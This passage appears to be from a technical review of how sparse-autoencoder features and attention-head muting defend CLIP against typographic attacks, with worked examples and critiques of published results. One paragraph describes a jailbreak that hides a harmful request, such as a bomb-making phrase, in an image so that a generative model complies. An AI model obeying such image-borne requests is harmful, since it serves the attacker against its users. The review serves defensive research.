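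*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering language models, tested the opposite rule, which raises a feature only when it is below the target. This did not significantly change how well steering worked. The paper also found that, with ordinary clamping, small target values affected the model much as large ones did. Both made the concept more prominent in the model's answers and made the model worse at following instructions. These results come from language models, but they are a reason to test several clamping values rather than assume that a smaller value has a weaker effect.

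### An apple labelled "iPod"

In an invented example, a photograph shows an apple with a note reading "iPod". CLIP's final vector for the image has 3 units along a direction for apples and 4 units along a perpendicular direction for the word "iPod". The vector for the caption "apple" points along the first direction, and the vector for the caption "iPod" points along the second. The image vector has length $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, so its cosine similarity is 3/5 = 0.6 with "apple" and 4/5 = 0.8 with "iPod", and CLIP classifies the image as "iPod".

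Three features represent the word, with activations of 1.6, 1.6 and 0.8. All three have the same decoder direction to keep the arithmetic simple, but in a real dictionary their directions would differ somewhat.

| Features ablated | Units of the word left | Similarity to "apple" | Similarity to "iPod" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | iPod |
| The weakest (0.8) | 3.2 | 0.68 | 0.73 | iPod |
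| One strong feature (1.6) | 2.4 | 0.78 | 0.62 | apple |
| All three | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | apple |

The model's answer changes once the word drops below the apple's 3 units, so an ablation has to remove more than 1 of the word's 4 units. Ablating only the weakest feature would leave the answer unchanged, and a researcher who had found only that feature might wrongly conclude that it has nothing to do with the attack.

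Missed features also make a defence vulnerable to stronger attacks. If a larger note raised every word feature by half, the word would have 6 units. Ablating one strong feature would then leave 3.6, and the label would again score higher, at 0.77 to 0.64. Ablating all three would stop the attack whatever the note's size, as long as no other feature represents the word.

That condition is hard to meet in CLIP. Joseph and colleagues counted 300 to 700 active features on a typical patch token with their L1-trained SAEs, compared with 20 to 50 per token for SAEs on the language model GPT-2. A word on a patch could be spread over many features.

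Scoring features one at a time can also understate their combined effect. In the example, ablating the features one at a time lowers the similarity to "iPod" by 0.07, 0.18 and 0.18, or about 0.42 in total, while ablating them together lowers it by 0.80. The slope-based estimates of Dreyer and colleagues measure single features, so they can miss joint effects.

Removing the whole word makes the vector the same as for an apple with no note, so no later layer can recover "iPod" from it. A model that depended on this vector could no longer read the note. Ablating one strong feature corrects the answer and leaves 2.4 units of the word, which might be enough to read it. Partial removal could therefore let the model both identify the apple and read the note, but with less protection against a bigger note.

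Clamping below zero doesn't help either. The formula allows negative targets, which add a feature's direction in reverse. Holding all three features at −0.8 would leave the vector with −2.4 units of the word, and its similarity to "apple" would fall from 1.00 to 0.78, the same as with 2.4 units of the word still present.

### Why the reconstruction error matters

Write $h=\hat h+\varepsilon$ for the SAE's reconstruction plus its reconstruction error. The formula above adds only the difference that the researcher wants to make, so $\varepsilon$ stays in the vector. Another common method changes the activations, decodes them, and substitutes the result for the original vector. This gives

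$$\hat h + \sum_{j\in S}(c_j-f_j)\,d_j = h' - \varepsilon ,$$

so everything the SAE failed to capture disappears, even if the researcher changes no features at all.

An SAE's reconstruction error can be large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations, leaving up to 35% in the error. According to *AxBench*, they added the error back when they clamped features. The top-k SAEs that Joseph and colleagues trained on CLIP explained 68% to 83% of the variance, depending on the layer, and 78% at the last layer.

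In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy CLIP loses from substitution. They trained top-k SAEs on the class token and used them to improve ordinary image classification by amplifying whichever features were active. The table gives accuracy for CLIP ViT-B/32 on three datasets, with all edits at the last layer.

| Dataset | Unedited CLIP (%) | Reconstruction substituted, no features changed (%) | Features amplified, reconstruction substituted (%) | Features amplified, only the difference added (%) |
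|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (common objects) | 61.1 | 58.2 | 62.7 | 64.5 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 51.8 | 48.1 | 49.4 | 52.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 56.6 | 36.3 | 39.5 | 58.1 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, passing the vector through the SAE lowered the score by 20 points, even with no features changed. The last two columns are not perfectly comparable, because the method in the last column also scales the difference and restores the vector's original length. But the second column, which involves no amplification, shows that substitution alone lowers the score.

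Whether an ablation succeeds can depend on how the researcher writes it back into the model. In the apple example, suppose the SAE reproduces all 4 units of the word but only 2.2 of the apple's 3 units. If the researcher ablates one strong word feature and adds only the resulting change to the original activation, the activation has 3 units of apple and 2.4 of the word, so the model answers with the apple. If the researcher replaces the activation with the edited reconstruction, it has 2.2 units of apple and 2.4 of the word, so the model answers with the label.

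Some experiments on vision-language models substitute the SAE's reconstruction for the original activations. Pach and colleagues clamped one SAE feature on every image token inside LLaVA and passed the decoded vectors to the language model without adding back the reconstruction error. They could make LLaVA's answers include or leave out the feature's concept. Any change in the answers combines the effect of the clamp with the effect of the reconstruction. Running LLaVA on the reconstructed tokens with no feature clamped would separate the two.

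*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), a study of language models, avoids the problem by using the SAE only as a source of directions. It adds a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the activation vector instead of replacing the vector with a reconstruction. This works well for strengthening a concept but less well for ablation, because the right amount to subtract depends on how strongly the feature fires on each image.

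Keeping the error can weaken a defence because the error may contain part of the written word. If it holds half a unit of "iPod", ablating every feature in the dictionary leaves that half unit in place. The difference can also be wrong if the SAE fits the images badly. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one SAE on all three datasets together, and on CUB-200 it reconstructed the vectors worse than predicting their average would have. Adding only the difference then lowered accuracy from 51.8% to 48.8%. An SAE trained on ordinary photographs could have similar trouble with attacked ones.

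### Projection

Projection removes everything in the vector that lies along a given direction, whichever feature put it there. For a direction $d$ of length one, the formula is

$$h' = h - \langle h,d\rangle\,d .$$

When the SAE's directions are all at right angles to each other and there is no bias or error, projection and ablation give the same result. SAE directions usually overlap, though, so the results usually differ.

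Consider a vector $h=2a+3b$, where $a$ and $b$ are feature directions of length one with a cosine of 0.5 between them. Ablating the first feature removes $2a$ and leaves $3b$. Projection first measures how much of $h$ lies along $a$:

$$\langle h,a\rangle = 2\times 1 + 3\times 0.5 = 3.5 .$$

Projecting out the first feature's direction, $a$, removes all 3.5 units along it. The first feature contributed 2 of these units, and the second contributed 1.5 because its direction, $b$, points partly the same way. The result is $-1.5a+3b$, which has no component along $a$. Ablating only the first feature removes its 2 units and leaves the 1.5 from the second.

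Whether removing those 1.5 units helps depends on what $b$ represents. If $a$ stands for the word "iPod" and $b$ is a missed feature for the same word in another handwriting, projection removes text that ablation leaves. It can also remove text in the reconstruction error, if that text lies along $a$. But if $b$ represents a real object, projection damages that object's representation. The vector's component along $b$ falls from 4 to 2.25 under projection but only to 3 under ablation.

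Projection can also change the model's activations on images that contain no writing. If the first feature is inactive and $h=3b$, ablating it changes nothing, but projection subtracts 1.5 units along $a$. Checking accuracy on clean images is therefore especially important for projection.

When several directions overlap, subtracting the component along each in turn can put back some of what an earlier step removed. The usual remedy is to find perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space, place them in the columns of a matrix $Q$, and compute $h'=h-QQ^\top h$. Removing more directions is more likely to remove parts of unrelated features. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau used learned projections to separate spelling from visual content in CLIP, and researchers have since used projection on text-reading features in PaliGemma 2, a generative model from Google.

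### Which layer and which tokens

An edit affects only the edited token and whatever later layers compute from it. If a researcher removes "iPod" from the class token in a middle layer, the patch tokens covering the note still encode the word, and a later attention head can copy it back into the class token.

For example, suppose that an edit after layer 8 removes all 4 units of the word from the class token. In layer 10, a head gives the patches on the note a combined weight of 0.4, and their value vectors carry 10 units of the word. The head adds $0.4\times10=4$ units back to the class token, and the model again predicts the written word. Liu and colleagues describe attention heads as the bottleneck through which written content reaches the class token, and their defence intervenes at the heads.

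Editing the class token after the last layer prevents attention from copying information about the word back into it from the patch tokens, because no attention step remains. Editing the patch tokens at that point would not affect CLIP's classification, which uses only the class token. However, a late edit must remove all the information about the word that has already reached the class token, including any effect the word had on how earlier layers processed the object. Editing the patch tokens earlier could stop this information from spreading to other tokens, but only if the SAE already represents the word clearly at that layer.

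Cleaning the class token is not enough in generative models that use the patch tokens. Pach and colleagues edited all of LLaVA's image tokens after the last encoder layer that the model uses. No later encoder layer could therefore restore a removed concept, but features that the edit missed would still reach the language model.

Editing several layers to stop the word from returning can disturb the model more than editing one. When Chatzoudis and colleagues amplified features at the last layer of CLIP ViT-B/16, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 64.0% to 68.1%. Amplifying features at the last two layers gave 65.7%, and at the last three 59.4%, which is worse than no edit. They were strengthening features to improve classification, so ablating text features might have a different effect.

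The best layer to ablate probably also depends on the concept. Joseph and colleagues ablated features that could mislead CLIP on two tasks without typographic attacks. They ablated hair features when CLIP classified the gender of celebrities, where blond hair was a misleading cue, and background features when it classified birds as land or water birds, where the background was misleading. They measured accuracy on the group of images that CLIP handled worst. Ablating hair features worked best at layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0 to 11), where accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. Ablating background features worked best at layer 2, where accuracy rose from 22.4% to 24.6%. Ablating random features produced no such gains.

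The researchers suggest that diffuse features such as backgrounds are easier to separate in early layers, before they mix with others, and localised features such as hair in later ones. By that reasoning, a word on a note should also be easier to separate in later layers. But the evidence is thin. Scores on the hair task move in steps of 0.56 points, which implies a group of 180 photographs, so the gain was only six photographs. When the researchers chose features by a looser rule that let other groups lose up to 4 points, the best layers became 9 and 5.

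### How well single features steer CLIP

When Joseph and colleagues compared features with neurons, they scored how strongly each unit can change CLIP's output. They clamped a feature to the same value on all patches and compared CLIP's probabilities for the 5,000 vocabulary words before and after. If $P_i(v)$ is the original probability of word $v$ for image $i$, and $\tilde P_i(v)$ is the probability after clamping, the feature's steerability over a set of images $I$ is

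$$S_f=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\sum_v\bigl(\tilde P_i(v)-P_i(v)\bigr)^2 .$$

Because the changes in probability are squared, the score is higher when the gain is concentrated on fewer words. If clamping moves nearly all the probability onto one word that had almost none before, the score is close to 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over ten such words, each contributes $0.1^2$ and the score is 0.1. The researchers counted a feature as steerable if it scored above 0.10, so a steerable feature is roughly one that can concentrate CLIP's answer on fewer than ten words.

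The clamping value was 150, because larger values produced no further change. Of 12,000 features sampled from the last layer, 1,322 (11%) were steerable. About 100 of these, including one for dragons, were "perfectly" steerable, meaning that clamping them moved all the probability to one concept. A feature labelled "apache" spread the probability over words related to helicopters, such as "aircraft" and "rescue".

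Features cover about 11% of the vocabulary, compared with 1% for neurons. These figures are for concept coverage, a related measure that uses a stricter threshold than the count of steerable features.

Joseph and colleagues offer several explanations for the features that did not steer CLIP. Some may not affect its output. Others may work only with related features, so that clamping one alone creates an unnatural vector. The vocabulary may also lack the right word. One feature promoted "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground", a coherent group that no single entry in the vocabulary describes.

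Clamping up either a feature for the printed word "iPod" or a feature for the device should move CLIP towards the caption "iPod", so the steerability score can't distinguish them. A feature for writing in general may score poorly because it favours no particular concept, even if ablating it would help against many attacks. Choosing features for a defence by their steerability could therefore discard some of the most useful ones.

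Clamping a feature up to 150 can show that it can produce a concept, but not that CLIP depends on it to represent that concept. Ablation removes only what the feature contributes for a given image, and other features may carry the same word. In the apple example, adding 150 units along the word's direction would make CLIP answer "iPod" for almost any photograph, but ablating the weakest word feature did not change the answer. Joseph and colleagues later ablated sets of features in their defence against typographic attacks, which tests more directly whether turning down text-reading features lets CLIP recognise the object again.

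## Ablating text-reading features to defend CLIP

In April 2025, Joseph and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether ablating text-reading features protects CLIP. They switched off 495 SAE features in the ViT-B/32 encoder and measured how often the model still named the object in photographs with misleading labels. Accuracy rose by 4 to 25 percentage points across the three test sets, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 points. However, an older defence that leaves the image encoder unchanged did about as well.

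### Choosing the 495 features

The SAE has 49,152 features and reads the residual stream after CLIP's last layer. To find the features that respond to writing, the researchers took photographs from ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and made a copy of each with misleading text added. They selected every feature whose average activation on the copies exceeded its average on the originals by more than a threshold $\tau$:

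$$F=\bigl\{\,j \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_T}[f_j(x)] > \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\overline{T}}}[f_j(x)]+\tau \,\bigr\}.$$

Here $D_T$ is the set of copies with text, $D_{\overline{T}}$ is the set of originals, and $\tau$ was 1. The rule does not require anyone to inspect or name features, so it avoids the problem of CLIP-based labels that confuse a word with its object. Both sets show the same scenes, so a feature that responds only to objects such as crates or bottles gets no advantage from the comparison.

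Averaging favours features that respond to almost any writing. Suppose the added words are spread evenly over 100 class names. A general writing feature that rises by 1.5 on every copy easily passes the threshold of 1. A feature that fires only on the word "tiger" is active on about 1% of the copies, so its activation on those would have to exceed 100 to pass. That is very high, given that clamping features to 150 was enough to push CLIP's output as far as it would go. The rule therefore probably misses most word-specific features, which Liu and colleagues found to be common in CLIP's late attention heads.

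A second step may recover some of them. Joseph and colleagues added every feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with that of a feature already in the set. In a space of 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{768}\approx0.036$, so a value of 0.2 would rarely occur by chance. But two directions at that threshold are still 78 degrees apart, and only 4% of the squared length of one lies along the other, so some of the added features could mainly represent something other than text. The two steps together produced the 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary, but the paper doesn't say how many came from each.

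The researchers tuned both thresholds on a validation set. For their other tasks, they tried values of $\tau$ from 0.000001 to 1. If they used the same range here, the chosen $\tau$ was the largest they tried, and a stricter threshold might have worked better.

### What the ablation achieved

The ablation was compared with Defense-Prefix, a method from *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) that adds a learned token to CLIP's captions. The table gives object accuracy on the three collections of real photographs.

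| Defence | RTA-100 (1,000 images) | PAINT (110 images) | Disentangling (171 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| SAE ablation | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The ablation increased the number of correctly classified photographs by about 60 on RTA-100, 4 on PAINT and 43 on Disentangling. Across all three sets, CLIP classified roughly 822 of 1,281 photographs correctly without a defence, 929 with the ablation, 945 with Defense-Prefix and 954 with both. The researchers selected the features using synthetic text and tested them on photographs of real labels, so the features must respond to more than the look of one kind of digital overlay.

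The large gain on Disentangling probably has more to do with the test set than with the features, because Defense-Prefix also gained far more there than elsewhere. The set has only 8 attack words, so a defence that happens to handle a few of them well can score much higher. The ablation's 6-point gain on RTA-100, which has 100 attack words, is a better guide to how well it would handle unanticipated words.

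CLIP still misclassified 28% of RTA-100 images after the ablation. Some of these errors may have nothing to do with the written labels, since the paper doesn't report accuracy for the same objects without them. It also doesn't report how often the remaining wrong answers matched the written word, which would show how much the text still influenced CLIP. The researchers didn't test whether the edited encoder could still read text.

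### How Defense-Prefix works and why the two combine

Defense-Prefix changes the captions and leaves the image alone. The caption "a photo of a dog" gains an invented word before "dog", and the only thing that training adjusts is the vector for this invented word. Azuma and Matsui trained it on pairs of ImageNet-100 photographs, one with a wrong class name printed on it and one without, using the loss

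$$L = L_{\text{defence}} + 3\,L_{\text{identity}}.$$

The defence loss is the ordinary classification loss on the attacked photograph, with the prefix in every caption. It falls as the caption for the real object scores higher relative to the others. The identity loss uses the unattacked photograph and measures how far the class probabilities with the prefix differ from those without it. Minimizing this difference keeps the prefix from changing the meaning of class names such as "dog".

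Both parts are necessary. Without the identity loss, average accuracy on ten ordinary datasets fell from 61.6% to 55.4%; with it, the average fell only to 60.9%. On the three collections of real attacks, the prefix raised the average from 46.8% to 64.5%. Accuracy on real attacks was only 55.7% when the prefix was at the end of the caption, and 48.1% when three tokens replaced the one.

The prefix doesn't change image vectors, so anyone who has already computed them for a large collection can keep using them. It also works in other systems that match images with captions. In RegionCLIP, an object detector built on CLIP, the prefix raised the detection score on attacked COCO images from 25.0 to 41.0 when the detector was given the correct object boxes. But a prefix can't protect a generative model that uses only CLIP's image encoder, because there are no CLIP captions to modify. Ablating features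 inside the encoder could help there if the edit reaches the patch tokens.

The two defences combine easily because one changes the image vector and the other changes the caption vectors. CLIP compares these vectors with a dot product, so the written word's contribution to a match is roughly

$$a_{\text{word}} \times b_{\text{word}},$$

where $a_{\text{word}}$ is how much of the word's direction the image vector contains and $b_{\text{word}}$ is how much of it the caption vector contains. With the invented values 0.8 and 0.5, the word contributes 0.40 to the match with the attacker's caption. If the ablation halves the first number, the contribution falls to 0.20. If the prefix halves the second, it also falls to 0.20, and with both defences it falls to 0.10. This ignores the rescaling of the vectors to length one, and nobody has checked that the prefix really works by weakening the word's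 direction in the captions.

By the same arithmetic, a second defence should add little once the first has removed most of the effect. The combination of the ablation and Defense-Prefix clearly helped only on Disentangling, where it classified about nine more photographs correctly than Defense-Prefix alone. It matched Defense-Prefix on RTA-100 and the ablation on PAINT.

### The claim of state-of-the-art performance

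Joseph and colleagues describe their results as state of the art for defending against typographic attacks. For the ablation alone, support for this claim comes from PAINT, where it beats Defense-Prefix by 0.01. That is about one of the dataset's 110 photographs, and each score has a sampling error of about 0.045. Defense-Prefix leads by about ten photographs on RTA-100 and seven on Disentangling. It would be fair to call the ablation competitive with Defense-Prefix. The claim has stronger support for the combined method, though mostly because of one small dataset.

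Defense-Prefix was also no longer the best available comparison. Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *CLIP in Mirror* (2024), had already beaten it with a method that requires no training. They relied on the fact that a mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog, while a mirrored word is usually nonsense. Their method encodes the photograph and its mirror image, giving the vectors $X$ and $X^f$, and treats the positions where the two have opposite signs as carrying text. The cleaned vector is

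$$X_v = X^f + X\odot M,$$

where $M$ is 1 at positions where the signs agree and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors position by position. Average accuracy on the three collections of real attacks was 68.7%, compared with 64.5% for Defense-Prefix and 47.4% for undefended CLIP. Accuracy on ordinary images rose slightly, from 61.6% to 62.0%.

Wang and colleagues also tested an even simpler defence, which classifies only the mirror image of the photograph. Across 13 attack datasets, most of them synthetic, this scored 56.0%, against 54.4% for their full method and 37.6% for undefended CLIP. They kept the original vector in the formula because an attacker could defeat simple mirroring by writing backwards. Mirroring a picture takes almost no computation, so a defence that requires training an SAE ought to beat it, but Joseph and colleagues did not compare theirs with mirroring.

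Comparing scores across papers doesn't settle the matter, because the undefended baselines differ. Undefended CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 47%, 50% and 43% on RTA-100, PAINT and Disentangling in tests by Azuma and Matsui, but 66%, 63% and 54% in tests by Joseph and colleagues. The two groups probably used different versions of the model. A model card on the sharing site Hugging Face, Prisma-Multimodal's *CLIP-B-32 Sparse Autoencoder x64 vanilla*, describes an SAE of the same size for a ViT-B/32 trained on DataComp, a large collection of captioned web images. Training data can change a model's vulnerability by tens of points, so a different version could easily explain the gap.

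Both papers tested Defense-Prefix, so their methods can be roughly compared through it. The mirror method beat Defense-Prefix by 4.2 points on average, while SAE ablation trailed it by 1.3. This suggests that the mirror method is stronger, but changing the encoder may affect the two defences differently, and only a test on the same model could confirm the result.

The ablation results may also not hold for larger encoders, because ViT-B/32 is one of the smaller versions of CLIP. Liu and colleagues tested Defense-Prefix on five other encoders, most of them much larger. On average it raised accuracy by 8.5 points on RTA-100, 12.7 on PAINT and 22.2 on Disentangling, and lowered it by 0.1 points on clean images. They left SAE ablation out of this comparison because of limited code availability. They suggest that steering with SAE features reaches about the same ceiling as Defense-Prefix, but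 one set of features at one layer of one encoder is too little evidence for a ceiling, particularly since adding the ablation to Defense-Prefix improved the result on Disentangling.

### Features compared with neurons

There would be little reason to train an SAE if ablating ordinary neurons worked just as well. Joseph and colleagues compared the two on their celebrity and bird tasks (CelebA and Waterbirds), applying the same selection rule to neurons and to SAE features. The table shows worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group of images that CLIP handled worst, using the best layer in each case. Under the strict rule, they chose thresholds that improved both overall and worst-group accuracy, while the looser rule allowed small losses in the other groups.

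| Task and rule | No ablation (%) | Neurons ablated (%) | SAE features ablated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, strict | 77.8 | 78.9 | 81.1 |
| CelebA, looser | 77.8 | 80.6 | 86.7 |
| Waterbirds, strict | 22.4 | 22.4 | 24.6 |
| Waterbirds, looser | 22.4 | 22.4 | 36.6 |

Ablating features worked better than ablating neurons in every row of the table. Under the looser rule, ablating features corrected 16 of the 180 celebrity photographs in the worst group, while ablating neurons corrected 5. On Waterbirds, ablating neurons did not change the score at any layer. Ablating features raised it by 14 points, but CLIP still misclassified nearly two thirds of the worst group.

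The researchers tried up to five SAEs per layer and reported the best, which gave SAEs more chances to do well. But the L1-trained SAE alone would have beaten the neurons, since it produced the best score in three of the four rows and reached 80.6% in the fourth, still above the neurons. SAEs probably do better because a neuron for blond hair also has several unrelated functions, so switching it off removes too much.

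Ablating random SAE features produced no comparable gains, but this is a weaker control than it appears. A top-k SAE that keeps 128 of 49,152 features activates only 0.26% of them on each token, so ablating most randomly chosen features changes nothing on a given token. A stronger control would ablate random features that fire about as often and as strongly as the targeted ones.

The researchers don't report whether they kept the SAE's reconstruction error, but these results suggest that they did, at least on these tasks. At layer 7, for example, random ablation left CelebA accuracy at exactly 92.78% overall and 77.78% in the worst group with several different SAEs. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction would probably have changed at least a few answers. It is unclear whether they also kept the error in the typographic experiment.

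The typographic experiment has no random or neuron control. Random ablation is unlikely to produce a 25-point gain, so the selected features almost certainly carry text. But a simpler method than an SAE might work as well. For example, one could average the difference between the vectors of the attacked and original photographs and project out that direction. Because the selection rule favours features that respond to writing in general, this single direction might capture much of the same signal.

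### Reproduction and later work

Joseph and colleagues state that they released their trained SAEs and code, and Prisma-Multimodal hosts an SAE for the last residual layer of CLIP ViT-B/32. Anyone with the weights could rebuild the defence by adding words to ImageNet-100 images and repeating the feature selection. They would have to guess details such as whether to use an L1-trained or a top-k SAE. That choice affects the threshold, because a difference of 1 in activation may not be equivalent across SAEs.

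No later study seems to have defended CLIP against typographic attacks by ablating SAE features directly. Researchers have modified attention heads instead. *Dyslexify* (2025), which shares authors with the SAE experiment, stops selected heads from contributing to the class token. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, by Liu and colleagues, adjusts attention weights.

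The SAE method could be extended to other layers. Joseph and colleagues ablated text features only after the last layer, although the best results on CelebA came from layers 7 to 9. *Dyslexify* reports that information about written words appears abruptly in the second half of CLIP's layers. Ablating text features soon after that point might prevent the word from affecting later processing of the object, but attention could copy information about the word back from any patch where the ablation missed it.

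Yan and colleagues list "adversarial attack defense" among the uses of interpretable features in CLIP, but they studied jailbreaks rather than misleading labels. Their attack puts a harmful request, such as a phrase about making a bomb, into a harmless-looking image to get a generative model to comply. Their defence alters the image until selected CLIP features match those of an image with a friendly phrase such as "peace and love". It does not ablate anything inside the model. Matching text-dominant features, which respond mainly to captions, reduced the attack's success rate from 80% to 25%. Matching the same number of random features reduced it only to 65%, so most of the benefit came from the choice of features.

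## Using sparse features to find the attention heads that read text

Researchers can also train a dictionary of sparse features, use it to find the attention heads that carry information about written words to the class token, and then turn off those heads without editing any feature. On five CLIP encoders, this raised average object accuracy on RTA-100 from 55.1% to about 70%. However, simpler ways of finding the heads work about as well, so the sparse features may contribute little to this gain.

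The approach only makes sense if different heads do different jobs. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) gives some support for this. It expresses the attention layers' contribution to CLIP's image vector as a sum with one term per head, and it describes late heads with specific roles, such as counting or location. If a few heads specialise in reading, muting them should remove the written word's effect on the image vector and leave most of the sum intact.

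### A separate encoder for each head

An ordinary transcoder for an attention layer reads the outputs of all the heads at once, so a single feature can combine parts of several heads. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu and colleagues gave each head its own encoder instead. If $x_i$ is the output of head $i$ and the layer has $h$ heads, their transcoder computes

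$$z=\sigma\bigl([W_1x_1,\dots,W_hx_h]+b_{\text{enc}}\bigr),\qquad \hat o = W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $\sigma$ keeps the 128 largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The target is $o$, the vector that the attention layer adds to the residual stream, and training minimises $\lVert o-\hat o\rVert^2$. Because $W_i$ receives only the output of head $i$, every feature belongs to exactly one head. The heads share a decoder, since the layer adds their contributions together.

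The researchers trained a transcoder for each layer in the last 20% of the network, where the heads' outputs resemble one another least. In ViT-B/16, each head gets 1,024 features. Separating the heads makes the reconstruction worse, so in ViT-B/16 it misses 8.8% to 12.0% of the variance, compared with 6.8% to 9.4% for an ordinary dictionary of the same size. The extra error doesn't directly weaken the defence, because the reconstruction never goes back into the model.

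### The Text Attribution Score

The next step is to measure how much each feature depends on patches that contain text. Liu and colleagues add a strip of text along one edge of each photograph, so they know which patches contain it.

Suppose the class token gives token $j$ an attention weight $a_j$. Let $g_j=\langle v_j,w_c\rangle$ be the match between the token's value vector $v_j$ and the encoder direction $w_c$ of feature $c$. The head's total input to the feature is $b_c=\sum_j a_jg_j$. If $s_j$ is the raw attention score, from which the softmax function computes the weight $a_j$, then

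$$\frac{\partial b_c}{\partial s_j}=a_j\,(g_j-b_c).$$

A positive slope means attending more to token $j$ would strengthen the feature. The slope is large only if the head already attends to the token and the token matches the feature better than the weighted average does.

The Text Attribution Score (TAS) is the average of the positive slopes over the text patches, with negative slopes counted as zero. Liu and colleagues compute the same average over the other patches, leaving out the class token, and combine the two into a normalised score between 0 and 1:

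$$\mathrm{nTAS}=\frac{\mathrm{TAS}_{\text{text}}}{\mathrm{TAS}_{\text{text}}+\mathrm{TAS}_{\text{other}}}.$$

For an invented example, take an image with three patches and the class token.

| Token | Attention $a_j$ | Match $g_j$ | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.2 | 0 | −0.44 |
| Patch with text | 0.4 | 4 | 0.72 |
| Patch with the object | 0.1 | 3 | 0.08 |
| Background patch | 0.3 | 1 | −0.36 |

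The total input is $b_c=2.2$. The text patch averages 0.72 and the other two patches average 0.04, so the normalised score is $0.72/0.76\approx0.95$. The object patch matches the feature nearly as well as the text does, but the head barely attends to it. The head's score is the average of the normalised scores for all its features.

### Choosing and muting the heads

Liu and colleagues compare each head with the others in its layer. They select heads whose average score is above

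$$\text{mean}+\beta\times\text{standard deviation},$$

and they choose $\beta$ using a small set of synthetic attacks. They also tried selecting heads by the Clarity Score, which is low when a feature's top images have little in common. Here they take the heads more than one standard deviation below the layer's mean. This second method is label-free, and it doesn't need images with added text either. Both thresholds are relative, so they tend to pick out a few heads in a layer even if none of its heads specialise in reading.

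To mute a head, the researchers redirect the class token's attention away from the image. With the class token as token 0, the new weights are

$$a'_0=\alpha,\qquad a'_j=a_j\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\sum_{k\ge1}a_k}\quad\text{for } j\ge1 .$$

The method sets $\alpha$ to 1, so the class token attends only to itself in the selected heads and receives nothing from the patches. Smaller values gave less protection against typographic attacks and made little difference on clean images. Any head that the selection missed can still pass information about the written word to the class token.

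Text reading seems to be spread across several heads. In an image with the word "cauliflower", a head in layer 10 of ViT-B/16 detected the word well, while a head in layer 11 detected it only partly. In another image, with the word "pot", the layer 11 head detected the word and the layer 10 head missed it. Muting only one of them would therefore leave some attacks unaffected.

### Results on five encoders

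The table shows averages over five CLIP encoders, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. For the fourth test set, an image-editing model added neon signs, billboards, watermarks and other realistic text to ImageNet-100 photographs.

| Defence | RTA-100 (%) | Disentangling (%) | PAINT (%) | Edited ImageNet-100 (%) | Clean ImageNet-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 | 81.5 |
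| Defense-Prefix | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 81.4 |
| *Dyslexify*, rerun by Liu and colleagues | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 81.3 |
| Heads chosen by Clarity Score | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 | 80.5 |
| Heads chosen by Text Attribution Score | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 | 81.1 |

The largest gain was 46.9 points, on Disentangling with ViT-H/14, where label-free selection raised accuracy from 39.4% to 86.2%. On RTA-100, which has far more attack words, gains ranged from 9.7 points on ViT-B/16 to 21.8 on ViT-H/14. Of the 20 gains from label-free selection on attacked images, 19 were statistically significant. The exception was ViT-L/14 on PAINT, where the 6.4-point gain had a confidence interval from −2.7 to 15.5.

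The abstract gives the loss on clean images as "up to 1%", but this is the average for label-free selection. ViT-bigG/14 lost 3.3 points (the main text gives 2.9), while the other four encoders lost between 0.3 and 0.8. With heads chosen by the Text Attribution Score, ViT-bigG/14 lost only 0.7. Some of the heads chosen by the Clarity Score in that encoder probably do useful work other than reading, since a feature for a colour or a texture could also score low.

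The comparison with other defences on Disentangling appears to mix different versions of the test set. Scores for undefended CLIP and the two head selections fit multiples of 1/160, but some scores for Defense-Prefix and *Dyslexify* fit only multiples of 1/180. In another paper by Liu and colleagues, whose scores fit 180 images throughout, undefended CLIP averaged 51.3% rather than 45.6%. Measured from that baseline, Defense-Prefix gained about 16 points and the *Dyslexify* rerun about 12. Label-free selection is still well ahead, with a gain of 37 points from its own baseline. PAINT has a similar mismatch, with 110 images in some rows and apparently 103 in others.

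Some attacks still get through. In their other paper, Liu and colleagues used a closely related method, which reduced how often CLIP chose the written word on RTA-100 from 38% of images to 17%, averaged over the five encoders.

### Random sets of heads

Muting any group of late heads might weaken the influence of text because all late heads pass information to the class token. Liu and colleagues tested this by drawing 20 random sets of heads for each encoder, each from the same late layers and with as many heads as the label-free selection. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points.

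| Encoder | Attacked images: selected heads | Attacked images: random mean | Attacked images: best random set | Clean images: selected heads | Clean images: random mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 | +11.8 | −0.4 | −11.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 | +11.7 | −0.3 | −8.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 | +16.5 | −0.5 | −4.3 |
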